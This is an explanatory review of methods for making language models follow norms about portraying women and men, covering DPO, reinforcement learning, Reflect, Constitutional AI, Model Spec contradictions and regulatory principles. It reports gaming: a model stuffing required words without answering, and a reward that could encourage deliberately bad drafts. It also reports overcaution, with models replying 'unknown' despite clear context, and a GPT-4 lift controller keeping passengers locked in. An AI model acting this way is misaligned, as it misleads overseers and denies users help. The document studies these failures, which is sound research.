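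The data explain part of the difference. The five models that supplied the DPO texts met every requirement in only 6% to 26% of cases. More than half of these successes came from prompts with a single requirement, and just 2% came from prompts with five. The DPO training data therefore contained few good examples of difficult combinations of requirements. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives further evidence that the data matter more than the loss. In its experiments, DPO with new pairs drawn from the model throughout training far outperformed DPO with fixed pairs and did slightly better than GRPO.

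Reinforcement learning also has trouble when few texts meet both requirements. If 0.1% of texts are balanced and the program samples 16 per prompt, as Pyatkin and colleagues did, 98% of the groups of 16 contain no balanced text. An all-or-nothing reward would give every text in such a group the same score, so the model would learn nothing from it. Pyatkin and colleagues instead add up the rewards for the separate requirements. This partial credit gives the model a way to improve, but it also rewards one-sided texts, so a developer might use it at first and later reward only texts that meet both requirements.

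Models can also satisfy the check and ignore the task. Pyatkin and colleagues asked a trained model how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required words such as "call", "physical" and "shoulder" in the answer. The model repeated the required words over and over and did not answer the question. Adding a general reward model for answer quality reduced this problem but slightly lowered the score for following requirements. With Mahesh's test as the reward, a model could learn to write "confident caring confident caring". *VerIF* (2025) combines programs with a reasoning model that checks what code cannot, and most norms about portrayal would need such a model.

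Developers who use a separate classifier for each part also need to be careful when they test it. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen passing text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. For a perfect detector of agentic words, Cieślak and Łubiński show that this equals

1 − q/2

where q is the share of failing texts that do contain an agentic word. As the model learns to use agentic words, most of its remaining failures lack only a communal one. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the detector's score falls from 0.90 to 0.55, although the detector is still perfect. Retraining it on the model's latest outputs can then damage it, because they include hardly any texts without an agentic word. Cieślak and Łubiński advise testing each classifier on failures of its own part and keeping such failures in its training data.

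### What the six-method comparison leaves open

The prompt never asked for both kinds of words, so GPT-4o's score of zero reflects only what it writes by default. A fair test of prompting would state the requirement. Similarly, the filter accepted texts with either kind. A filter that required both would have scored 100%, but it would have needed many attempts. GPT-4o used agentic words in 5.9% of its texts and communal words in 6.9%, so if the two are unrelated, about one text in 250 would pass.

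Nullspace projection removes information about gender and cannot add words. Mahesh concludes that it erased nearly all the agentic and communal words, because 95% of the texts generated with it had none. But 80% to 87% of the texts from GPT-4o and the two large Llama models also had none, without any intervention. The effect of the projection is unclear without a figure for the unmodified 8B model.

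The models also differed in size. Ctrl-G ran on GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, while the trained methods used a model with eight billion. Differences in style and variety may therefore come from the models rather than the methods. Ctrl-G had already been used with a seven-billion-parameter model in the work that introduced it, so a closer comparison was possible.

Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite advantage because its templates contained the twenty words later used in the test. Its score therefore shows that the model learned to put listed words into familiar sentence patterns, not that it would portray people in a balanced way in a full letter. The sentence "The nurse rewrote the ward's safety rules and sat with frightened patients" shows both initiative and care, but it fails the test because it contains none of the listed words.

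Other sentences pass even though they are stereotyped. "The nurse was caring but far too bold for a woman" and "The engineer was confident until she had to be helpful to customers" each have a word from both lists. The openings in Mahesh's test also don't mention gender, so the results cannot show whether a model describes women and men differently. A model could score 100% while calling every male engineer "decisive and friendly" and every female one "competitive and accommodating".

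## Written principles as the condition

Word lists can pass stereotyped sentences and reject fair ones, because a norm about how people are portrayed concerns what a text conveys. Developers can instead give a model the written principle and have it infer what the principle requires of each answer. They can put the principle in the prompt, have the model criticise and revise its answers against it, or train the model on it.

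As an example, take the principle "Portray women and men as equally competent". A hospital manager asks for a reference letter for Anna Weber and mentions three facts. She has run a 24-bed ward for six years, she redesigned its medication round, and patients love her. The model writes:

> Anna is a warm and caring colleague whom everyone adores. Patients love her gentle manner, and she has been a great help in running the ward.

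This letter and its later version are both invented. The letter presents the head of the ward as a helper and omits the medication round. None of its words are insulting, so a classifier trained on abusive texts might not flag it.

### The principle in the prompt

The hospital can write the principle into the system prompt, so that its wording becomes the condition C. The model then applies what it learned in training about how instructions relate to the texts that follow them, without a separate program to estimate the chance that the finished letter will comply. This should make "Anna has run the ward" more likely and "Anna has been a great help" less likely.

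This takes one line of text and works with any commercial model. But the model has to choose the letter's first words before there is a letter to judge. If it opens with Anna's warmth, it may continue that way for the usual length of a short letter.

### Critique and revision

A finished letter is easier to judge. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, describe a procedure in which a single model writes an answer, evaluates it and, if necessary, rewrites it:

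1. The model receives the request with the whole constitution, meaning the list of principles, and writes a first answer.
2. It scores this answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. Anna's letter might get a 2 for equal competence.
3. If any score is below 3, the model writes a critique and then a revised answer. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer unchanged.

One critique of the letter could be that it describes Anna as helping with the ward, when she runs it, and omits her redesign of the medication round. The revised letter might read: "Anna has run our 24-bed ward for six years and redesigned its medication round. Patients love her kindness."

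The critique comes before the revision so that the model can use it while rewriting. A critique written afterwards could only justify the finished text. The threshold in step 3 saves computation and protects good answers from needless changes. The model can repeat steps 2 and 3, but Bell and colleagues used one round in all their main experiments. Their instructions for evaluating and revising are the same for every constitution, so adding a principle means adding a line to the list.

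### Scores and violations

One study tested GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small open model Mistral 7B on two collections of prompts, many designed to provoke bad answers. It used 500 single questions from one collection and 500 longer conversations from the other, with a constitution written for each.

The principles were deliberately unusual, to test whether the models could follow norms their developers had not trained them on. The twelve principles for the single questions include taking the perspective of the least advantaged party, using gentle humour, adding postcolonial critiques and considering consequences for seven generations. The ten for the conversations include presenting several views where cultural norms differ and mentioning major events in US history. No principle in either set is about gender.

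The judge model, the full-sized GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on every principle, and scores of 1 and 2 counted as violations. The judge agreed with human raters on whether an answer violated a principle about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

| Constitution | Model | Score, prompt only | Score, Reflect | Violations, prompt only | Violations, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
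| Twelve principles | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Twelve principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| Twelve principles | Mistral 7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Ten principles | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Ten principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Ten principles | Mistral 7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Reflect raised every average score and reduced violations by 27% to 81%. The largest gains were mostly on the principles the models had followed least well. Average scores can understate the effect on serious failures. With twelve principles, GPT-4.1 mini's score rose by only 0.098 (the paper's text says less than 0.01), but its violations fell by more than half.

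The percentages are per principle, so they understate how many answers broke at least one. A rate of 3.5% across twelve principles means an average of 0.41 violations per answer, down from 0.93. If violations of different principles were independent, about a third of the answers would still contain a violation.

These violations were also not very rare to begin with. A test with only three principles (honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness) is closer to a test of rare failures, because GPT-4.1 mini already followed all three well. Its violation rate fell from 0.267% to 0.200%. With 500 prompts, that would be a drop from four cases to three, too small to establish a benefit. Developers also train their models to avoid open sexism, so the gain from a principle against it could be just as hard to detect.

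The gain from the twelve principles also varied with model size. The smallest GPT-4.1 model improved from 4.10 to 4.61, while the largest, which had less room to improve, went from 4.85 to 4.93.

A higher score does not always mean a better answer. In one conversation, a parent wanted to motivate a child to do chores, and Mistral suggested a reward system and a checklist. It then scored this answer 1 because it lacked US history, and added a reference to families working together in the Great Depression. The new answer follows the constitution more closely but is no more useful to the parent.

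Bell and colleagues suspect that their judge model favours answers that explicitly mention each principle. Such a mention would be a serious flaw in a reference letter. "Anna is as competent as any man" mentions equal competence, but an employer learns nothing about her work from it, and it suggests that her competence was in doubt.

### Cost and side effects

Reflect used an average of 3,717 tokens per request with the twelve principles, five times as many as the prompt alone. With the three familiar principles, it used 591, or 3.7 times as many as the prompt alone, probably because fewer answers needed revision.

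A more thorough procedure, adapted from the earlier Self-Refine, reduced violations of the twelve principles to 1.8% after one cycle and 1.4% after several, using about 7,300 and 20,700 tokens respectively. These rates are roughly half of Reflect's 3.5% or less, though Bell and colleagues call them comparable. On the three familiar principles, this procedure did slightly worse than the prompt alone.

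The principles had little effect on factual reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about 95%. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 87.6% to 85.8%, but it fell by the same amount when the principles were only in the prompt, so the revision step was not the cause.

### Training on a fixed set of principles

A principle in one service's prompt does not apply when users reach the model through another service. Training can make the principle part of the model's ordinary behaviour. The best-known method for this is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022.

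In the first stage, a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In Anna's case, the training example would pair the manager's request with the improved letter and leave out the principle and the critique. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and a language model decides which one fits a principle better. Developers use these decisions to train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning. People write the principles but do not have to compare the letters.

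*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits. The method considers one randomly chosen principle at a time, although an answer may have to satisfy many at once. It also fixes the principles during training, so a hospital that wanted to add its own would have to retrain the model.

Reflect can supply similar training data as a by-product. Without principles in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1.68 on the twelve-principle constitution. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,664 revised answers, it scored 4.60, almost as high as with the full procedure. DPO on 1,364 pairs of first and revised answers raised the score only to 1.70. The learning-rate setting for DPO was a twentieth of that for fine-tuning, so this comparison, like Mahesh's, is weak evidence against preference training.

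The fine-tuned models could do worse than the ordinary model when they used the Reflect procedure themselves. Bell and colleagues suggest the models had learned to name the principles and imitate the form of a compliant answer, so their self-evaluation may have passed answers that complied only on the surface.

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024. The company chooses its written safety policies first, then trains a model on their text and on examples of reasoning that apply them. The model can then recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering, without having the policy in its prompt.

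### The laboratories' published principles

OpenAI publishes its written standard as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI justifies the change by saying that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

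Fairness is not one of the five values. The closest is care, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A model could infer from this that a reference letter should state what Anna achieved. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for AI to be fair, but mainly in the sense that many people should have access to it. An earlier version of the Spec, discussed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, prohibited hateful content directed at protected groups. Anna's letter would not break that rule, because it is friendly.

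The Spec also defines who may set a condition, which the formula P(X|C) does not specify. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what both allow. If the hospital writes the equal-competence principle into its letter-writing tool, a manager using the tool should not be able to turn off the principle unless the hospital allows it.

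According to new text quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows only the literal instructions fails in cases nobody fully anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. The recommended course is to raise the issue and leave the decision to the person. If the manager asked for a letter only about Anna's kindness, the model could write it and point out that an employer would not learn from it that she runs the ward.

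Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue. In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It lists fair and equal treatment among many values for the model to weigh.

A rule such as "A reference letter must state the person's position and one achievement" is easy to check and would catch the faulty version of the letter, but it doesn't apply to a bedtime story about a nurse. A principle such as "Portray women and men as equally competent" applies to both, though the model must first interpret it for each. Worked examples can help with this, but Mowshowitz objects that many of the new ones in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

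Publishing a standard does not ensure that models meet it. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

### Training a model to apply any principle

A hospital, a school and a bank may want the same model to follow different principles. Reflect-Reasoning, the successor to Reflect from November 2026, therefore trains a model to apply whichever principles its user chooses. The trained model writes a draft, an evaluation, a critique and a final answer in one pass.

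Bell and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using a pool of 125 principles originally drawn from people's statements about how AI should behave. Each training request included a random selection of these principles, so a model could not succeed by learning one fixed list.

The first phase, supervised fine-tuning, taught the model the format of the process. The model in training wrote a draft, and GPT-4.1 decided whether to keep or revise it and supplied the critique and the revision. Two thirds of the examples contained a revision.

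The second phase used reinforcement learning to improve the quality of the reasoning. A judge model compared the final answer with the draft and rewarded an improvement. This reward alone would have encouraged the model to write bad drafts. In Anna's case, it could describe her as a helper on purpose and then earn the reward for correcting this. The judge therefore also compared the draft with the original model's answer to the same request. Each win added one point, each loss subtracted points, and winning both added two more, before weighting. Other parts of the reward covered the format, the length and the answer's rank among several attempts.

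The researchers measured what each phase contributed for one of the models, Tulu 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model, which had the principles in its prompt. The trained model won 78% of comparisons after the first phase and 95% after both, with ties counting as half a win. It won 89% when the original Tulu model replaced the stronger judge in the second phase, so the gain did not depend entirely on learning from a more capable judge.

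### Principles and cases that nobody listed

The main argument for using written principles is that they apply to situations their writers did not foresee. A principle about equal competence, provided the model understands it, applies to every kind of slight against someone's competence, such as calling the head of a ward "a great help". A word list would need new entries for each kind, and a classifier would need new examples.

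Reflect-Reasoning gives direct evidence that this skill extends to new wording. On 16 principles the researchers had kept out of training, the five models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the original models, which had the same principles in their prompts. Against an adapted version of Reflect, they won 66.8% to 86.9%. Human raters preferred the new method in about 85% of the comparisons they judged.

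One of the 16 principles is that the model should not encourage racism or sexism or write anything racist or sexist. Bell and colleagues report only totals for all 16, so readers cannot tell from the results how well the models followed this one. The subject was also not new to the models, since their training principles included "universal equality" and respect for human rights. The test shows that the models could apply a new formulation of a familiar kind of norm.

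Professional codes from finance and medicine were further from the training data. The trained models won 51.5% to 82.4% of comparisons against the prompt alone in finance and 63.0% to 90.5% in medicine, but in both fields only two of the five models had significantly fewer violations than before. Bell and colleagues set aside mixed results for a legal code of 53 principles because they could not validate the judge on that code.

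On the held-out principles, Reflect-Reasoning won about 77% of comparisons with a seven-billion-parameter baseline trained with Constitutional AI. Testing on held-out principles favours Reflect-Reasoning because it was designed for new principles, while Constitutional AI is meant for a fixed list.

Some of Reflect-Reasoning's advantage over prompted Reflect comes from revising more often. The trained models revised at least 91% of their drafts, and one revised all of them, so they had nearly stopped choosing between keeping a draft and revising it. When both methods revised, Reflect-Reasoning still won 55% to 83% of comparisons, but for two models the result was consistent with no advantage.

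Its final answers were also twice as long on average, at 568 tokens against 284. Among answers no longer than those from prompted Reflect, two of the three models with enough examples kept a clear advantage, while the third won only 45%. Counting the prompt, it used fewer tokens than prompted Reflect, 2,148 against 3,487. But it generated more, at 1,424 tokens per request against 805 for prompted Reflect and 238 for the original model, and generating tokens usually costs more than reading them.

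### The model as interpreter

None of the methods based on written principles guarantees compliance, because they only change probabilities. Reflect can even introduce a violation while correcting another.

A further difficulty is that the same model both writes the text and interprets the principle. Suppose 20 of 100 letters belittle a woman's work. If the model detects 14 of these and repairs 12, eight faulty letters remain. But the learned associations that lead a model to write "a great help in running the ward" may also prevent it from detecting a problem with the phrase. If it detects only four of the 20, at least 16 remain. Using a different model as the critic could help, unless both learned the same associations.

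A model may also apply a principle too broadly. Bell and colleagues tested this with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In half of the questions, the context does not give the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". An example would be "Anna and Mark work on the ward. Who runs it?" In the other half, the context gives the answer, for instance by adding that Anna runs the ward.

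An original model and its trained version were given one of two lists of principles, or none. The principles in one list were to avoid stereotypes and rely on the context, and those in the other were to choose people based on stereotypes. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Principles in the prompt | Context leaves the answer open | Context gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
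| Original | None | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| Original | Against stereotypes | 92.4% | 48.8% |
| Original | For stereotypes | 4.5% | 89.4% |
| Reflect-Reasoning | None | 45.1% | 80.0% |
| Reflect-Reasoning | Against stereotypes | 97.0% | 5.4% |
| Reflect-Reasoning | For stereotypes | 98.2% | 10.8% |

Principles against stereotypes stopped the original model from guessing, but also made it miss about half the answers that the context supplied. After training, it missed nearly all of them, mostly by replying "unknown". A model with this fault would give that reply when asked who runs the ward, even if the context stated that Anna does. The list included an explicit instruction to use the context, so these replies violated the principles. Bell and colleagues emphasise that bias did not increase and mention the loss of accuracy only in an appendix.

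The last row suggests that the content of the principles had little effect on the trained model's answers. The model replied "unknown" to most questions under both lists, even though the two lists require opposite behaviour. Perhaps the topic of stereotypes was enough to make it cautious. Requests for an unbiased answer had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, which chose "neither" even when one group should have received support.

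Earlier training can override a written principle in other ways. When Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a constitution for Reflect, the model's answers became more combative, but it still did not help with truly harmful requests. This is reassuring if someone writes a malicious principle, but it also means an organisation cannot assume its text alone determines the outcome, especially when the text conflicts with the model's earlier training.

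People can at least read the critique, unlike a steering vector or a reward score. If the model wrote in its critique of Anna's letter that "a great help" was a fair description of running a ward, the hospital would know which misunderstanding to correct in its principle. But Bell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, so the hospital still needs to read the letter even when the critique is sensible.

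## Principles that are unclear or in conflict

A hospital with a good critic model can still get inconsistent letters if the principle itself is faulty. A principle is vague if there are cases it does not settle. "Portray women and men as equally competent" rules out calling a woman who heads a ward "a great help", but it does not settle whether two sentences about a woman's skill are too few when a man's letter has three.

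A principle is ambiguous if it has two readings. "Women and men must appear equally often" could apply to each story or to all stories together. A story whose only character is a woman can pass only on the second reading.

Two principles conflict when no output can satisfy both. Suppose a model must use gender-neutral wording and change only what the user asks it to change. If a user asks it to correct the spelling in a speech that mentions "the chairman", every corrected version breaks one of these principles.

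Someone has to decide where a vague principle applies, which reading of an ambiguous one to use, and which of two conflicting principles takes priority. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that if the drafters leave these decisions open, the people and programs that rank outputs for training end up making them.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure how unclear a rule is by asking several judges whether a text complies with it. If a share p of the judges answer yes, the disagreement is the entropy

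D = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

D is 0 if all judges agree and 1 if they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. A vague rule and an ambiguous one can get the same score, so D cannot be used to tell why the judges disagree.

Five open language models judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from an early constitution for Claude. The most disputed rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. At least one judge dissented on 94% of the texts. The average disagreement score of 0.81 implies that about half the texts split the judges three to two. For a rule about opposing torture and slavery, at least one judge dissented on 24% of the texts.

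The equality rule probably did so badly because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. One judge may fail a recipe because it doesn't recognise a right to equality, while another passes it because it doesn't violate that right. He et al. note that constitutional training methods do not explicitly check whether a rule applies to the case.

The disagreement was almost entirely between models. When a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, applied the equality rule under twelve different instructions for reading it, its verdicts hardly changed, and the rule was the most stable of the 56. A developer who tests a principle with only one model could therefore think it is clear when another model would apply it differently. For this reason, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing models from different vendors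 and using their disagreements to find the passages that need rewriting.

### Remedies borrowed from law

Courts have long had to apply unclear rules. Legislatures and agencies rewrite them, earlier rulings bind later ones, and judges follow conventions for reading legal texts, called canons. He et al. tried two of these remedies on language models.

In the first, they gave all five judges the same strategy for interpreting a rule. They wrote twelve such strategies, based on legal theories and canons. A narrow reading keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, while a broad one follows the rule's purpose. Under "negative implication", judges assume that anything missing from a list was left out on purpose. Under "omitted case", judges may not apply a rule to situations it does not cover. The table shows the average disagreement for three of the five rules they tested.

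| Strategy given to all judges | Recognise equality | Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | Prefer human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Narrow | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Broad | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Negative implication | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Omitted case | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Of the twelve strategies, negative implication worked best for the equality rule and worst for the rule about assumptions, so an operator would have to test strategies on each rule separately. Even negative implication left much disagreement about equality.

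When the models weren't told how to interpret the rules, they tended to read most of them broadly, but most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. A model that reads this rule narrowly might overlook a slight that contains no openly sexist statement.

The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. A language model proposes revisions, a judge applies each one to difficult conversations under all twelve strategies, and a program keeps the revision that causes the least disagreement. Another version trains the rewriting model with reinforcement learning and also rewards it for staying close to the original wording. He and colleagues did this for five rules, though not for the equality rule. The best revisions reduced disagreement from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

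One of these rules required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule requires that they "not promote or condone" them. The revised rule is easier for judges to apply because a text that never mentions torture now plainly complies, but it also requires less. A similar revision of the equal-competence principle would forbid belittling Anna Weber but no longer require her letter to mention the medication round she redesigned.

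Models also seem to follow prohibitions more reliably than obligations. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test based on professional codes of ethics, the models below the top three conformed to prohibitions on 28.7% of tasks and to obligations on 14.3%.

Judges can agree on how to apply a revised rule even when the revision has changed its meaning. One revision changed "minimize long-term risks for humanity" to require at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Anyone can check whether a text contains a song, but six of seven human reviewers found that the rule's meaning had changed significantly. He and colleagues conclude that people must review the revised rules.

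### Contradictions in a published specification

Clear rules can still contradict each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec by studying how models behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters. Twelve models answered the requests, and each answer was then scored from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

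Three judge models then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Spec. By majority vote, they found problems with all five answers to 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the Spec.

The judges often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Judges could split in the same way over a letter that leaves out a woman's main achievement.

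Models' behaviour is only indirect evidence of whether a specification contradicts itself. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, and a contradiction stays hidden if they all resolve it the same way. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* and examine the wording itself. They split the August 2026 version of the Spec into 405 rules, each with the situation it covers and the behaviour it requires. They then grouped related rules of the same rank and had Claude Opus 5 search each group for pairs of rules that no single answer could satisfy.

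For each pair of rules that seemed to contradict each other, Claude had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the Spec resolved the conflict. It reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without these requirements, it reported 221, and the reviewers confirmed three. The surrounding text therefore resolves most apparent contradictions.

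In one confirmed case, a developer's program sends the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and requests only a translation. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out the false premise. In a second case, a user wants a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. The model must clearly condemn violations of fundamental human rights, but must also help with fiction without imposing a point of view. A novelist who wants a speech against votes for women could run into the same problem.

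Another confirmed case is less convincing. A mother who has put her child at risk asks the model to tell her that she is not a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance and the other forbids flattery, but the model can follow both by withholding the reassurance, since the first rule does not require it. OpenAI's Spec team responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. The company has since reorganised the Spec, so some of these conflicts may no longer exist.

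### What makes a principle usable

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes nine criteria for principles, drawn from political theory and constitutional design. The table explains five of them, with invented examples of principles that fail each one.

| Criterion | Requirement | Principle that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | It treats everyone affected equally and without bias | "Mention women's achievements" |
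| Generality | It applies in many different contexts | "Write 'chair' instead of 'chairman'" |
| Clarity | Its wording and intent are unambiguous | "Be balanced about gender" |
| Coherence | It doesn't contradict the other principles | "Never mention gender", next to "Make women visible" |
| Constancy | It stays relevant over time | "Match the labour statistics for 2024" |

The other four are moral grounding, acceptability to a diverse community, feasibility and resistance to distortion. More general principles are often less clear, while the rule about "chair" is clear but useless for most texts.

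Bell and colleagues also tested where good principles come from. In an existing method, inverse constitutional AI, a language model is given pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and it guesses principles that would explain their choices. But many principles can explain the same choice. In one example, a user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer answer, which might suggest a principle about detail, but the written reason was that the shorter answer seemed dismissive when it asked the user to rephrase "in English".

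*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that two language models derived very different principles from the same set of preferences. Yet the two lists predicted people's choices almost equally well, with accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0%.

The new method uses the annotators' written reasons and survey answers about how AI should behave. A language model rephrases these as principles, a program groups similar ones, and the model summarises each group. The final list takes five principles from each source. The survey adds concerns that rarely come up when people compare ordinary answers. For example, words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey answers but 0.7% of the annotators' reasons.

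Of 51 people who compared the complete lists, 41 personally preferred the new one and 10 preferred the one derived from preferences alone. Excluding ties, the new list won 96% of comparisons on moral grounding and 74% on coherence. The advantage disappeared when another 50 people rated single principles from both lists on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Reasons and survey answers | Preferences alone |
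|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.08 | 4.33 |
| Generality | 4.34 | 4.40 |
| Clarity | 4.02 | 4.18 |
| Constancy | 4.27 | 4.40 |

Of these four differences, only the one in fairness is statistically significant, and it favours the older method. This is understandable, because the older method produced advice such as using paragraphs and answering the question directly, which hardly anyone would call unfair. The list contains nothing about bias or harm, but a person would notice that only after reading all of it.

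The experiment cannot show how much the written reasons contributed, because the new list also drew on the survey. The coherence ratings are only impressions, since nobody searched for requests where two principles conflict. Under the new list, responses should favor natural expression over rigid structure and also give step-by-step instructions, which could conflict when a user wants a recipe.

### When authorities state different principles

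Developers also have to deal with principles from public authorities. In legally non-binding recommendations to governments, the Council of Europe and UNESCO call for substantive equality and for AI systems without gender stereotypes.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers must take effective measures against discrimination, including by gender, at every stage from choosing training data to running the service. The same article requires them to uphold "core socialist values".

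In July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order states that ideological biases or social agendas built into models can distort the quality and accuracy of their outputs. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most destructive of these ideologies, and its examples include manipulating how outputs represent the sexes.

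The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

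The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned these principles into procurement rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts for language models must require compliance, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules do not cover national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply them there. They expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

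Agencies have since added their own guidance. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, including its unbiased AI principles. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final language includes some changes that industry groups requested and takes effect on 19 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued guidance on the two principles the same month.

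One text can often satisfy all these authorities. A letter stating that Anna runs her ward is both truthful and free of stereotypes, and a history of an all-male parliament should not invent female members under any of these rules.

The principles can conflict when facts don't settle the matter, as in a story about a construction worker whose gender the user leaves open. A developer might train the model to make half of these characters women to counter a stereotype, as UNESCO's recommendation suggests. A US agency could regard the same training as an ideological judgement. The neutrality principle doesn't specify whether neutral means an even split, the proportion in labour statistics or the proportion the model produces without such training. The exception for prompted judgements should apply if the user asks for equal numbers, but it doesn't resolve the conflict when users don't ask.

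A developer could sell differently configured models in different countries. OMB's memo allows US agencies to ask vendors about changes they made to comply with foreign regulations, such as those in China or Europe, but it does not prohibit these changes.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

**Ranking** puts one principle above another in advance. If the instruction to change nothing ranks above neutral wording, "chairman" stays in the speech. Ranking is predictable and easy to check, but rankings are usually incomplete. OpenAI's Spec ranks rules by level of authority, but in about a third of the possible pairs among the 405 rules that Xie and colleagues extracted, both rules have the same level. One constitution in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) has six principles, which form 15 pairs, but its five priority rules directly cover only five of those pairs, including fairness and autonomy.

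A strict ranking of principles also doesn't account for how much is at stake. He et al. gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans above obeying them. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut them in, and it kept the doors closed even after the researchers told it that sixteen hours had passed and one passenger was crying.

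**Weighing** scores each possible answer on every principle and chooses the one with the highest weighted total. Suppose keeping "chairman" scores 5 for fidelity and 2 for neutral wording, while replacing it scores 3 and 5. With equal weights, replacing it wins by 8 to 7. If fidelity counts twice, keeping it wins by 12 to 11. The outcome depends on the weights, and nobody has an objective way to set them. A gain on one principle can also hide a loss on another. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models under four constitutions for medical ethics, and no constitution improved scores on all four principles. This was partly because the models already scored high on doing good for the patient, which left little room for improvement.

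**Asking the user** works well for the speech because one short question settles whether "chairman" should stay. But asking takes time, and it is impossible when a program sends the request and no one is there to answer. The user may also be the wrong person to decide. Anna has an interest in how her letter describes her, but only her manager is in the conversation. And no user can waive a legal ban on discrimination.

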